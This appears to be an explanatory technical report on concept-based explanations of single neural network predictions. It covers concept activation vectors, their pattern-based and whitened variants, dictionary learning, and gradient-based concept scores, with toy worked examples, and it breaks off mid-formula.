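# Concept-based explanations of individual neural network predictions and their use in deciding what to do

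## What it means to explain one prediction by concepts

A concept-based explanation accounts for a single output of a neural network in terms of properties that people can name. For a photograph classified as a zebra, the explanation might list stripes as contributing heavily to that answer, grass a little, and the blue of the sky hardly at all. Research on such explanations is part of explainable artificial intelligence, which aims to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people.

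The properties on the list are the concepts. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, define a concept as any notion that natural language can describe. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, gives examples at several scales: a rainy scene, a person, a leg, wood as a material, green as a colour. Neural networks compute with long lists of numbers without such names, so Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, described interpretation as translating from the space of those numbers into the space of human concepts. They did this with concept activation vectors, each of which is a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers that stands for a concept. Much of the later work builds on these vectors.

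### From an image to a score

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the one before. The numbers that a layer computes for a picture are its *activations* for that picture. If the layer computes 512 numbers, each picture corresponds to one point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's *latent space*.

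It helps to split the network in two at some layer. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) writes the network as f(x) = h(g(x)), where g maps the image x to the layer's activations and h maps those activations to the output. The information about the image that can be recovered from the activations depends on g, and its effect on the output depends on h.

A neural network that classifies inputs ends by computing one number for each class, the *logit*, and predicts the class with the highest logit. In the common design that *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes, the network computes the logit for a class by multiplying each activation in the last layer before the output by a weight for that class, adding up the results (a *dot product*), and then adding a constant. Suppose that layer has only three activations, and a photograph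 of a zebra produces the values (2, 0, 1). If the weights for "zebra" are (1.5, −1, 0.5) and the constant is −0.5, the zebra logit is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × (−1) + 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 3.

A *direction* in the latent space is also a list of numbers, one for each activation, usually scaled to length one. Suppose the direction for "striped" is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The *concept activation* is the dot product of this direction with the activations, 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2, and it measures how far this photograph lies along the striped direction.

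The *gradient* of a logit lists how fast the logit rises as each activation rises. In the toy network, the gradient of the zebra logit is the list of weights, (1.5, −1, 0.5), and its dot product with the striped direction is 0.9 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.3. A step of 0.1 along that direction therefore raises the logit by 0.13. Kim and colleagues use the dot product of the gradient of h at g(x) and the concept direction as the sensitivity of a class to a concept for one input. In the toy network this sensitivity is the same for every picture, because the logit is a weighted sum of the activations at the cut. At an earlier cut, h is no longer linear, so the gradient differs from picture to picture and gives the change in the logit accurately only for very small steps.

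### Three answers to "why this prediction?"

The most familiar way to explain a single prediction is with a heatmap, also called a saliency or attribution map, which colours the pixels that most influenced the output. Fel and colleagues show its limits with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a standard network classified as "shovel". The heatmap shows which regions influenced the prediction, but the viewer has to guess what in those regions suggested a shovel. Their concept explanation of the same error has two concepts, which they label "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and people who clear snow from a driveway tend to wear ski pants.

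People can also be very confident when they misread heatmaps. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, then tested the networks on pictures without captions to determine whether they were using the object or the caption. They showed heatmaps to 50 people and asked how important the object and the caption had each been to the network. People correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

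Concepts can also be used to explain a whole class rather than a single prediction. Kim and colleagues compute the share of a class's pictures for which the sensitivity to a concept is positive. By this measure, red was important for fire engines and stripes for zebras. They also examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. For the mild grade, the score was fairly high for a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade, and the network did often grade mild cases as moderate. This is more useful to someone repairing the network than to a doctor looking at one patient's photograph, because a class score of 0.8 means that the concept did not raise the logit for one picture in five.

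The heatmap is a *local* explanation, which concerns a single prediction, and the class score is a *global* one, which concerns a model's behaviour over a class or dataset. A list of concept scores for one case is also local, but it uses the same kind of concepts as a global explanation. The direction for "striped" comes from many examples and stays the same for every picture, while the score is calculated for each one. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a bird that a network correctly identified as a Northern Flicker. The heatmap highlighted the head but did not show whether the colour or the shape of the eye and the red stripe had mattered. The dotted texture of the plumage had the highest concept score. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) explains why the network chose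 one class over another by dividing the difference between their logits among concepts, separately for each image.

The extra vocabulary seems to help people, but the evidence is uneven. Achtibat and colleagues trained one of two classifiers to exploit a black border around the picture, then asked participants to judge from explanations whether the border had influenced a prediction. Participants with concept explanations recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it had one and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of the cases where it had none. With the best of the four heatmap methods, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. However, participants rated the concept explanations less clear than any of the heatmaps. Fel and colleagues measured how well people could predict a network's answers on new pictures after studying explained examples, relative to people who had seen no explanations.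 For huskies and wolves, their concept explanations scored 1.53, against 1.34 for the best heatmap. For leaves, the scores were nearly equal (1.15 and 1.13), and for two species of fox, people did worse with concept explanations than with none (0.87).

### What a list of concept scores presupposes

Either a person chooses the concepts in advance and collects examples of each, or an algorithm searches the network's activations for recurring patterns and a person names the patterns afterwards. Lee and colleagues point out that the second approach still requires labelling work. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that they chose names such as "red spot" and "black eyes" based on their own subjective reading of example pictures.

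A list of concepts can also omit the one the network used. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, imagine a network that detects a brain disease and scores highly for sex, age and income. It may still be using a genuine sign of the disease that nobody put on the list. Yeh and colleagues give an extreme example, a model that takes a row of independent coin flips and answers "yes" whenever the number of heads is odd. Someone who knows every flip can predict the answer perfectly, but if even one flip is unknown they can only guess, however long the row. So a nearly complete set of concepts can explain nothing, and scoring each concept separately doesn't reveal this.

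Whoever produces the explanation also has to choose which layer of the network to analyse. Kim and colleagues found that simple classifiers could detect colours from the activations at every depth, while objects and people became easier to detect in later layers. Fel and colleagues report that distinct concepts can merge in late layers, as the network groups images of the same class together. Because the choice of layer can affect which concepts are detectable and distinct, an explanation that omits the layer is incomplete, as is one that omits the concept set.

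### What "the concept mattered" can mean

Even with a good concept set and a suitable layer, a sentence such as "the stripes mattered" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

It may mean that *the concept is present in the activations*. A loan officer who has read a handwritten application could say afterwards whether the handwriting was neat, though this may have had no bearing on the loan. The same can happen in the toy network. If the direction (0.55, 0.83, 0) stands for "grass", the zebra photograph has a concept activation of about 1.1 along it, but the dot product of the direction with the gradient is almost exactly zero. The activations contain information about grass, but more grass would leave the zebra logit almost unchanged.

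Rane and colleagues produced this situation in a real network. They pasted an image of a microscope lens into photographs of skin lesions and compared two classifiers, one trained without the lens and one trained with it in 40% of the melanoma pictures. On the same test pictures, the early layers of both classifiers contained information about the lens, so anyone who examined only an early layer would have found it in both. In the classifier trained without the lens, that information faded from the fourth layer before the output onwards. In the other, it accounted for a large share of the variation in each layer's activations all the way to the logits. This measure is statistical, but the comparison is persuasive because the experimenters controlled what each classifier had learned from.

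The sentence may instead mean that *the output depends on the concept*, as a taxi fare depends on waiting time. On the same route, a longer wait raises the fare. Similarly, a network's output would change if the concept's representation changed and the rest stayed fixed. This report calls that dependence *reliance*. A network can seem to rely on a concept that is only correlated with one it uses. Yeh and colleagues describe a classifier that uses only an animal's colour, in a dataset where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The direction learned for "cat" will lie close to the one for "white", so "cat" can receive a high score even though the classifier doesn't rely on it. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) object that existing concept methods either fail to establish a causal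 link to the prediction or establish it only for single concepts. Their own method tests for a causal link by erasing concepts.

Saying that a concept explains a prediction may instead mean that *changing the concept in the world would change what happens*. Suppose a gardener sees dry soil and drooping leaves and predicts that a plant will die. Watering the soil can save the plant, but tying the leaves upright will not, even though the prediction may depend on both signs. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) states that the input always causes the model's prediction but rarely causes the true state of affairs being predicted. A change that flips the prediction may therefore leave that state of affairs unchanged.

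The two effects can differ in size even within one dataset. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) wrote equations for an artificial world in which facts about job candidates influence one another and the candidates' qualification, and used a language model to turn each candidate into a CV. They could then change one fact, use the equations to update everything that depends on it, generate the altered CV and compare a classifier's output on the two versions. They think a local explanation should estimate this difference; its average over cases is the global counterpart. The difference is broader than reliance, because facts further down the chain change as well. The equations also gave them the true effect of a candidate's race in that world. Classifiers trained on the data could track the true effects, while some general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o, barely reacted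 to demographic facts. Since the world was the same for all of them, what a model's output depends on is a property of that model and does not by itself establish anything about the world.

### Three things called "intervention"

The literature uses "intervention" for steps that bear on different claims, so separate words are needed.

An *activation edit* changes numbers inside the network. Achtibat and colleagues took a picture of a safe with a watermark across it and set to zero, one after another, the 20 internal filters that responded most relevantly to the watermark. The network's confidence changed, but the filters turned out to be helpful without being decisive for the answer "safe". An edit of this kind tests reliance. (Toker and colleagues also speak of interventions when they alter a fact behind a CV; that is a changed input, and the network itself stays as it was.)

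In a *concept correction*, a person replaces a concept value that the model got wrong, and the model then recomputes its prediction. This requires a network that passes its prediction through a layer of named concept values. Yeh and colleagues caution that a correction may not work as the user intends when the concept set is incomplete. A correction can improve the prediction, but it does not change the prediction target.

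A *real-world action* is a step outside the model, such as watering a plant or telling a person something. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara, 2021) proposes that if "does not know what the beep means" is the most important concept behind a network's prediction of a rescue player's next move, it could be appropriate to tell the player what the beep means. Can a concept score for one prediction justify telling the player, and if not, what more would someone need to know?

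## Finding the directions that stand for concepts

To score the concept "does not know what the beep means", researchers first need a direction in the latent space that represents it. They estimate this direction from data because the network's directions are not labelled, and two methods can give different directions for the same concept in the same network.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues' method starts with two sets of inputs, one that shows the concept and one that mostly does not. For "striped", an analyst might collect photographs of striped objects and random photographs. Some of their concept sets contained only 30 pictures from a search engine.

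The analyst runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer and records the activations, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier takes the dot product of the activations with a vector of weights and compares the result with a threshold. Activations whose dot product equals the threshold form a flat boundary. The weight vector is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side. Scaled to length one, it is the concept activation vector (CAV) for "striped" at that layer.

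The vector stands for whatever distinguishes the example pictures from the random ones, which may not match the name the analyst gave the examples. To see what a CAV had captured, Kim and colleagues sorted other pictures by their similarity to it. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV learned from photographs of CEOs, the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in those photographs.

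Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have vectors that lie close together. If the difference between them matters, the analyst can replace the random pictures with examples of the competing concepts, for instance by training "striped" against dotted and meshed textures. Kim and colleagues call the result a *relative* CAV.

A classifier returns a vector even when the "concept" set is a random batch of pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if its class scores differ consistently from 0.5, the value expected for a meaningless direction. This test removes directions with no stable relation to the class, but those that pass may still represent the concept inaccurately.

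### Why a classifier's weights can point away from the concept

Suppose a layer has two activations. Stripes raise the first by 1 and do not change the second, so the direction for "striped" should be (1, 0). Brightness raises both activations equally.

| Photograph | Brightness | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, dark | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Plain, bright | 2 | (2, 2) |
| Striped, dark | 0 | (1, 0) |
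| Striped, bright | 2 | (3, 2) |

The first activation alone does not separate the striped photographs from the plain ones, because it is higher for the bright plain photograph than for the dark striped one. Subtracting the second activation from the first removes the brightness and gives 0 for both plain photographs and 1 for both striped ones. A classifier trained to maximize the gap between the two sets therefore has weights of (0.71, −0.71), which is 45 degrees away from (1, 0). The negative weight only cancels the brightness. If the rest of the network used only the second activation, stripes would not affect its output, but a step along this CAV would.

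Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Navigating Neural Space* that this happens in real networks. They use *distractor* to mean anything in the activations unrelated to the concept, including other concepts. The scale of the activations can also turn the vector. When they multiplied the activation that carried the concept by 1,000 in a two-dimensional experiment, the classifier's weight on it shrank in proportion, so the CAV turned away from the concept. Rescaling all activations to a common range beforehand prevents this, but they note that people commonly skip that step.

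Their remedy is to turn the calculation around. An ordinary classifier predicts the label from the activations, while their *pattern-based CAV* predicts each activation from the label. Let t be +1 for pictures with the concept and −1 for pictures without it. The entry for an activation a is then

cov(a, t) / var(t),

the covariance of the activation with the label divided by the variance of the label. For the four photographs, this gives 0.5 for the first activation and 0 for the second, so the vector points along (1, 0) as it should. When the label has only two values, the result has the same direction as the *difference of means*, which is the average of the activations with the concept minus the average without it. Here that is (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0).

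Pahde and colleagues tested the remedy on concepts whose true direction they could measure. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and generated artificial birds whose parts they could swap. They found the true direction for each image by comparing a network's activations with and without the concept. The pattern-based vectors were closer to the true directions than the classifier's vectors were, in all 13 convolutional layers of the network they examined and on all three datasets. The paired images make this good evidence, but it covers only concepts that an experimenter can add to an image or swap out. It would be much harder to make two recordings of a player that differ only in whether the player knows what the beep means.

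The difference of means cancels brightness only if the two sets of photographs are equally bright on average. If the striped photographs were one unit brighter, the difference would be (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1), and a high score for "striped" could then be due to brightness.

### Separate directions for reading and writing

The classifier's vector is still useful for detecting whether a concept is present. Along (1, 0), the bright plain photograph has a concept activation of 2 and the dark striped one has only 1, so the plain photograph wrongly ranks higher. The classifier's weights rank them correctly. Pahde and colleagues say that classifier-based vectors may be the better choice for detection.

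Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, give each concept two directions. The *encoding direction* s is the one in which the activations move as the concept becomes stronger. The *decoding direction* w is the one whose dot product with the activations recovers the concept's strength. For a single concept, they write the activations as

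x = αs + βd,

where α is the strength of the concept, d is the direction of a distractor and β is the strength of the distractor. If w·s = 1 and w·d = 0, then w·x = α. In the example, s is (1, 0), d is (1, 1) and w is (1, −1). The bright striped photograph is (3, 2) = 1s + 2d, and its dot product with w is 3 − 2 = 1, the strength of the stripes.

Doumanoglou and colleagues use the decoding direction to locate a concept in an image and the encoding direction to find out how the output responds when the concept changes. A concept's contribution to one prediction depends on how strongly it is present and how the output responds to it, so a local explanation needs both directions.

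Their method learns the pairs without labelled examples. It works on patches, the small regions of an image for which the layer computes separate lists of activations. It sorts the patches into clusters so that each patch belongs to only a few, and the boundary of each cluster gives a decoding direction. It then estimates the encoding direction with a covariance formula like that of Pahde and colleagues, but only from patches that contain the concept. Including other patches would distort the direction because some concepts exclude each other. For example, a patch that shows a car rarely shows a tree, so the direction for "car" would partly mean "no tree".

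The method also uses the rest of the network to guide the search. It shifts each image's activations to a point where every concept detector is at its decision boundary, and it favours directions that make the network's prediction there as uncertain as possible. This assumes that a network's class prediction is uncertain when the evidence about the concepts is ambiguous.

Doumanoglou and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with three concepts and two distractors, generated from a multi-concept version of the equation above. The method recovered the true encoding directions, and each detector found exactly one concept, so this shows that the method works when the equation holds. The true directions in real image networks are unknown, but they report that the method's directions were often considerably easier to interpret than those from older methods, including matrix factorisation.

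### Concept whitening

Another option is to change the network so that its directions are easier to find. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) point out that nothing in ordinary training keeps concepts apart in the latent space. If all the activations lie far from zero, the vectors from zero to the examples of any two concepts point almost the same way. In one standard network, they found that the average cosine similarity between examples of different concepts was about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

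A *concept whitening* layer replaces one of the network's layers and processes the activations z in three steps. The first step, centring, subtracts the average activations μ. In the example with four photographs, the average is (1.5, 1), so the dark plain photograph moves from (0, 0) to (−1.5, −1).

The second step multiplies the result by a *whitening matrix* W, which removes the correlations between the activations and gives each a variance of 1. W must satisfy WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. For the four photographs, Σ has the rows (1.25, 1) and (1, 1), and one suitable W has the rows (2, −2) and (0, 1). This matrix moves the dark plain photograph to (−1, −1), the bright plain one to (−1, 1), and the two striped ones to (1, −1) and (1, 1). The four points are now the corners of a square, with stripes along the first axis and brightness along the second.

 

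Many other matrices satisfy the same condition, because rotating the square by any angle doesn't change the variances or correlations. Chen and colleagues use W = EΛ^(−1/2)Eᵀ, where E contains the eigenvectors of Σ and Λ contains its eigenvalues. This matrix generally leaves the square tilted.

The third step corrects the tilt with a *rotation matrix* Q. Its columns q₁, q₂, and so on have length one and are at right angles to each other, and each chosen concept is assigned one column. Training adjusts Q so that the examples of each concept extend as far as possible, on average, along that concept's column. The layer's output is Qᵀ W(z − μ), and its first number is the concept activation for the first concept.

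For 20 batches at a time, training holds Q fixed and adjusts the other weights to classify the main dataset better, while updating μ and W as running averages. It then holds the rest of the network fixed and uses a batch of concept examples to update Q, keeping its columns at right angles. The concept examples can come from a different dataset. Chen and colleagues classified scenes such as bedrooms and airfields, and used cropped pictures of objects as concept examples.

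Networks that were already trained needed only one more pass through the data. The accuracy of four networks changed by less than one percentage point, for example from 54.5% to 53.9% in one and from 54.7% to 54.9% in another. The average similarity between different concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05. It stayed at about 0.74 in a comparison network that was trained to classify the concepts along its axes but was not whitened, so concept labels alone were not enough to separate the directions.

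The name of an axis can still mislead. When Chen and colleagues whitened the second layer, the pictures that scored highest on the "airplane" axis had a white or grey object on a blue background. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on "airplane" than on "bed". In deeper layers, it ranked higher on "bed".

Whitening also removes the correlation between concepts that often occur together, such as airplanes and sky. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing all correlation may be too strict, and suggest grouping related concepts and removing only the correlations between groups. Another drawback is that the explanation applies to the retrained network, so it cannot account for a prediction the original network has already made.

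To measure how important a concept is, Chen and colleagues shuffle only the values on its axis among the test images, then divide the network's new loss by its original loss. If the loss rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the importance is 1.5. A value of 1 means that the shuffling made no difference. "Airplane" was important for recognising airfields but had a value near 1 for bedrooms. This is a global measure because it averages over many images. The effect on any single photograph would depend on which other photograph's value it received.

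### Directions found without labelled examples

*CRAFT*, a method by Fel and colleagues, starts with all the pictures the network assigned to a class. It includes the misclassified ones because leaving them out could hide the patterns behind the errors. It then cuts the pictures into crops and runs each crop through the network up to the chosen layer.

The activations form a table A with one row for each crop. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* approximates this table as a product,

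A ≈ UVᵀ,

in which U and V contain no negative numbers. Each column of V is a concept direction, and each row of U lists how much of each concept one crop contains. If the two directions are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), for instance, a crop with activations (2, 1, 3) contains 2 of the first concept and 1 of the second. The algorithm searches for the U and V that make the squared error of the approximation as small as possible. Because there are no negative numbers, concepts can only add to each other, which tends to produce patterns that people find meaningful. The method requires activations that are never negative, a condition that many image networks meet.

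For a new picture, the algorithm keeps the directions fixed and finds the non-negative amount of each that best reproduces the picture's activations. A person names each concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. If those crops seem to have nothing in common, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops with the largest amounts of the concept and factorise their activations at an earlier layer, which can split the concept into clearer parts.

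*Archetypal SAE* (2025) describes CRAFT and sparse autoencoders as two versions of *dictionary learning*, which represents activations as combinations of directions from a learned list, the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts the activations x into a list of coefficients z, and the decoder multiplies z by the dictionary D to produce a reconstruction, x̂ = zD (Brzozowski and Chung, *Ablating Archetypes*, 2026). Each row of D is a direction, and there are usually more directions than activations.

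Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together so that the reconstruction comes close to the original activations. It also has to keep most of the coefficients at zero, since otherwise the autoencoder could copy the activations without finding useful patterns. This can be done by keeping only the k largest coefficients for each input and setting the rest to zero, or by adding a penalty that grows with the size of the coefficients. Sparse autoencoders use the same training algorithms as other neural networks, which makes them practical for very large collections of activations.

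Both the factorisation and this kind of training favour directions that help reproduce the activations, without using the network's output. A direction can therefore be easy to name and still have no effect on the prediction.

### Concepts without a single direction

All these methods assume that a concept corresponds to one direction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows, where this assumption fails. The network's last layer has to keep the four classes apart, but it doesn't have to put the two striped animals on the same side of a linear boundary.

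Suppose tigers lie at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A linear classifier can separate each animal from the other three, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction.

Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a region that can consist of several clusters. They use a *kernel*, a function that is large for two nearby points and small for two distant ones. The *concept density* at a point is its average kernel value with the examples that have the concept, minus its average kernel value with the examples that don't. With the kernel exp(−distance²), the density of "striped" in the example is about 0.48 at the tigers and the zebras, and −0.48 at the lions and the cows. They train a classifier to draw the region's boundary, which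 can curve because the classifier uses the kernel.

They compared this classifier with the linear one on handwritten digits, heartbeats and photographs of birds, and found that it recognised concepts in new examples substantially more accurately, especially in the deeper layers. They also scored each class by the share of its examples that lie inside the region and by the share with a positive sensitivity to the CAV, and compared both scores with human labels. Across classes and concepts in the bird dataset, the region score had a correlation of 0.86 with how often the concept appeared, against 0.52 for the CAV score. This second comparison gives the region score an advantage, because the CAV score was designed to measure how the output responds to a concept rather than how often the concept appears.

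A region can show whether a concept is present in a single case, but it does not give one fixed direction along which to test the output. But many concepts may not need a region. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's study of a network that predicted deaths from prostate cancer, a classifier with a straight boundary recognised the five grades of the disease with 90% to 100% accuracy.

### How much a direction changes between runs

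Repeating the same procedure can give a different direction. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn substantially different dictionaries, so they may explain the same prediction with different concepts. *Archetypal SAE* proposed making the dictionaries more consistent by building each direction as a weighted average of representative data points.

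Brzozowski and Chung dispute that this works. They point out that the two runs in the original comparison started from the same dictionary, so their dictionaries already matched before training. When they trained on a small language model from different random starting points, the distance between two archetypal dictionaries fell to about 0.35, while that between two ordinary ones fell to about 0.17. At least in this setting, the constraint made the dictionaries less consistent.

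CAVs vary because each run uses a different sample of random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) prove in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that, under fairly mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The variance followed this pattern in their experiments with images, tables, and text, and with models that combine images and text.

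The sensitivity of one input to a concept is the dot product of the CAV with a gradient that stays the same from run to run, so its standard deviation also falls as 1/√N. Halving it takes four times as many random examples. Suppose the sensitivity for one photograph is 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.1 when N is 50. Stripes could easily appear to support the prediction in one run and oppose it in the next. With 5,000 random examples, the standard deviation would be about 0.01 and the sign would almost always be the same.

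Class scores, by contrast, count only how many inputs have a positive sensitivity, and inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero can keep switching sign even when N is large. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of these scores often stopped falling, and they recommend averaging over several runs. For a single case, reporting the size of the sensitivity and its spread over repeated runs is safer than reporting only its sign.

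Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means with as many random examples as the budget allows, because it was the most stable method for a given amount of computing time. They also found that different ways of computing a CAV gave very similar vectors, which is hard to reconcile with the divergence that Pahde and colleagues measured. However, they had no true directions to compare with, and methods can agree and still be wrong. Computing both the difference of means and the classifier's weights for the case at hand takes little compute, and a large angle between the two vectors may mean that distractors are affecting the weights.

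Adding random examples does not correct for a poor set of concept examples. The 1/N result applies to a fixed set of concept examples, and one widely used collection has only about 50 for a typical concept. If all 50 pictures of striped objects were taken outdoors, a larger N would give a more precise estimate of a direction that mixes stripes with daylight. Recomputing the score without some of the concept examples shows how much it depends on them.

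## Scoring a concept by its activation and by gradients

Once researchers have a direction for a concept, they can score the concept for one prediction with a short calculation. There are several scoring methods, and they can rank the same concepts in quite different orders.

Suppose a network's zebra logit depends on three concepts at some layer, "striped", "mane" and "grass", whose directions are at right angles to each other. If a photograph has concept activations a, b and c along these directions, the rest of the network computes

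logit = 2·min(a, 1) + 0.5·b + 0·c.

The term min(a, 1) is the smaller of a and 1, so stripes raise the logit only until a reaches 1. One photograph has a = 3, b = 2 and c = 5, which gives a logit of 2 + 1 + 0 = 3.

| Score | Striped | Mane | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Directional derivative | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2 | 1 | 0 |

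### Four scores for one photograph

The *concept activation* is v·z, the dot product of the concept direction v with the photograph's activations z. Grass scores highest because the photograph contains a lot of it, although grass has no effect on the logit. To sort pictures, Kim and colleagues used cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. The cosines here are 0.49, 0.32 and 0.81, so grass still scores highest.

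The *directional derivative* is the sensitivity from the toy network at the start, ∇h(z)·v, where h is the part of the network after the chosen layer. It is the rate at which the logit changes when the activations move a very small distance along v. The mane scores highest, at 0.5. Stripes score zero because a is already past 1, where adding a few more stripes doesn't change the logit. Researchers call this *saturation*.

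*Gradient times activation* multiplies the first two scores to give (∇h(z)·v)(v·z). The mane's score becomes 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the amount it adds to the logit. Stripes still score zero because their gradient is zero.

*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017 as a way to score input features, avoids the problem by looking at more than one point. It starts from a *baseline*, a reference input with activations z′, and moves in a straight line to the actual activations z. The score for a concept is the distance covered along its direction, multiplied by the average gradient on the way:

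(v·(z − z′)) × ∫₀¹ ∇h(z′ + t(z − z′))·v dt.

From a baseline of zero, the activation *a* for stripes rises from 0 to 3, passing 1 after a third of the path. The gradient for stripes is therefore 2 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. It averages 2/3, so stripes score 3 × 2/3 = 2. The mane scores 2 × 0.5 = 1 and grass scores 0. The three scores add up to 3, the difference between the logits of the photograph and the baseline. This property is called *completeness*. *Guided by Stars* (2025) applies integrated gradients to concept activations instead of raw inputs to weigh concepts in a time-series classifier.

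All of these numbers are correct, but each is useful for a different question. The score of 2 for stripes helps explain why the logit is 3 rather than 0, but someone deciding whether to add a few stripes to the picture to raise the logit needs the score of 0. Knowing that stripes are the most important concept in an explanation is therefore not enough to predict the effect of a small change in stripes.

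### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline, so changing the baseline can change the scores for the same photograph. If the baseline has a = 1, stripes score 0 because the whole path lies in the region where stripes make no difference. If the baseline is a photograph of a plain horse in the same field, with a = 0, b = 2 and c = 5, stripes score 2 and the other two concepts score 0.

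A black or white image may not be a neutral baseline for a network, though people often choose one because it seems to contain no information. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, trained a network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones, then gave it several common baselines. The predicted probability of "vertical" was 62% for a black image and 100% for a white one. With the white baseline, a correctly classified vertical bar therefore leaves almost no difference in probability to divide among concepts. Random noise gave an average of 60%, but only because the network assigned a very high probability to "vertical" for some noise images and to "horizontal" for others.

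A baseline with a neutral prediction avoids this. Schrouff and colleagues searched for activations close to the image's own that produce such a prediction, which they call an *entropy-maximizing* baseline. It gave 50%, as intended. But it suits the question "why this class rather than a neutral prediction?", which may not be what a user wants to know.

### When the rest of the network is a weighted sum

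The example's scores for stripes differ because min(a, 1) stops increasing once a reaches 1. If the first term were 2a, the logit would be 7, and gradient times activation and integrated gradients from zero would both give scores of 6, 1 and 0.

Many classifiers compute their logits as this kind of weighted sum from the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. Fel and colleagues later proved that certain attributions, including gradient times input, are optimal at that layer under deletion and insertion tests. In a deletion test, the experimenter sets concepts to zero one at a time, from the highest score down, and a better scoring method makes the output fall faster. In a weighted sum, setting a concept to zero lowers the logit by the concept's weight times its activation, regardless of which concepts were already removed, so no order lowers the logit faster than going from the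 largest product to the smallest.

The argument requires the output to be linear in the amounts of the concepts. This is true of a logit but not of a probability, which also depends on the logits of the other classes. Removing a concept must also mean setting its amount to zero, and the concepts must add up to the activations. Any part of the activations that a factorisation or a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct gets no score. Even when all these conditions hold, the result concerns only the order of the scores, not whether the concepts are named correctly.

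This result does not hold for the directional derivative. In a weighted sum, the gradient is the same for every picture, so "mane" would get the same score in a photograph showing only a zebra's hindquarters as in one showing its neck.

At earlier layers, the choice of score matters more and has to be made by experiment. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) scores how much each concept in one layer contributes to a concept in a later layer. It compares several attribution methods by inserting and deleting the earlier concepts in order of score. Integrated gradients gave the sharpest rise on insertion and the steepest fall on deletion.

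### From one photograph to a class

Kim and colleagues' class score, TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), is the share of a class's examples for which the directional derivative is positive. Suppose five zebra photographs have stripe activations of 3, 2, 0.5, 4 and 1.5. The derivative is positive only for the third, whose activation is below 1, so the TCAV score for stripes is 0.2. Yet stripes contribute 2, 2, 1, 2 and 2 to the five logits, an average of 1.8.

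The score can also be too high. If the weight on grass were 0.001 instead of 0, the derivative for grass would be positive in every photograph and its TCAV score would be 1. With a weight of −0.001, the score would be 0. Kim and colleagues note that the score depends only on the signs of the derivatives and that one could use a measure that accounts for their size. An advantage of counting signs is that it avoids comparing the sizes of gradients, which have no fixed scale.

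Their significance test does not reliably detect the problem, because a tiny gradient that always has the same sign produces scores that differ consistently from 0.5.

### Integrated gradients along a concept activation vector

Schrouff and colleagues found this failure in the network that classified bars. Each bar was red or green and vertical or horizontal, with colour independent of orientation. The network classified every test image correctly, and its output hardly depended on colour, changing by only 0.0011 on average when a bar's colour was changed. Yet a linear classifier could separate red from green perfectly in the activations of every layer, and TCAV rated colour as significant in two of the three layers.

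Their remedy, *integrated conceptual sensitivity* (ICS), applies the integrated-gradients formula above with a CAV of length one as the direction v and the predicted probability as the output. They average the scores over a class to get a global score that keeps the size of each effect. In the bar network, the ICS scores for colour were close to zero, while those for orientation were about 50 percentage points for vertical bars and −50 for horizontal ones.

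The formula has a simple form in one special case, which helps in reading the scores. For the last layer of a two-class network and a baseline at which the network is undecided,

ICS = cos²θ × (p − 0.5),

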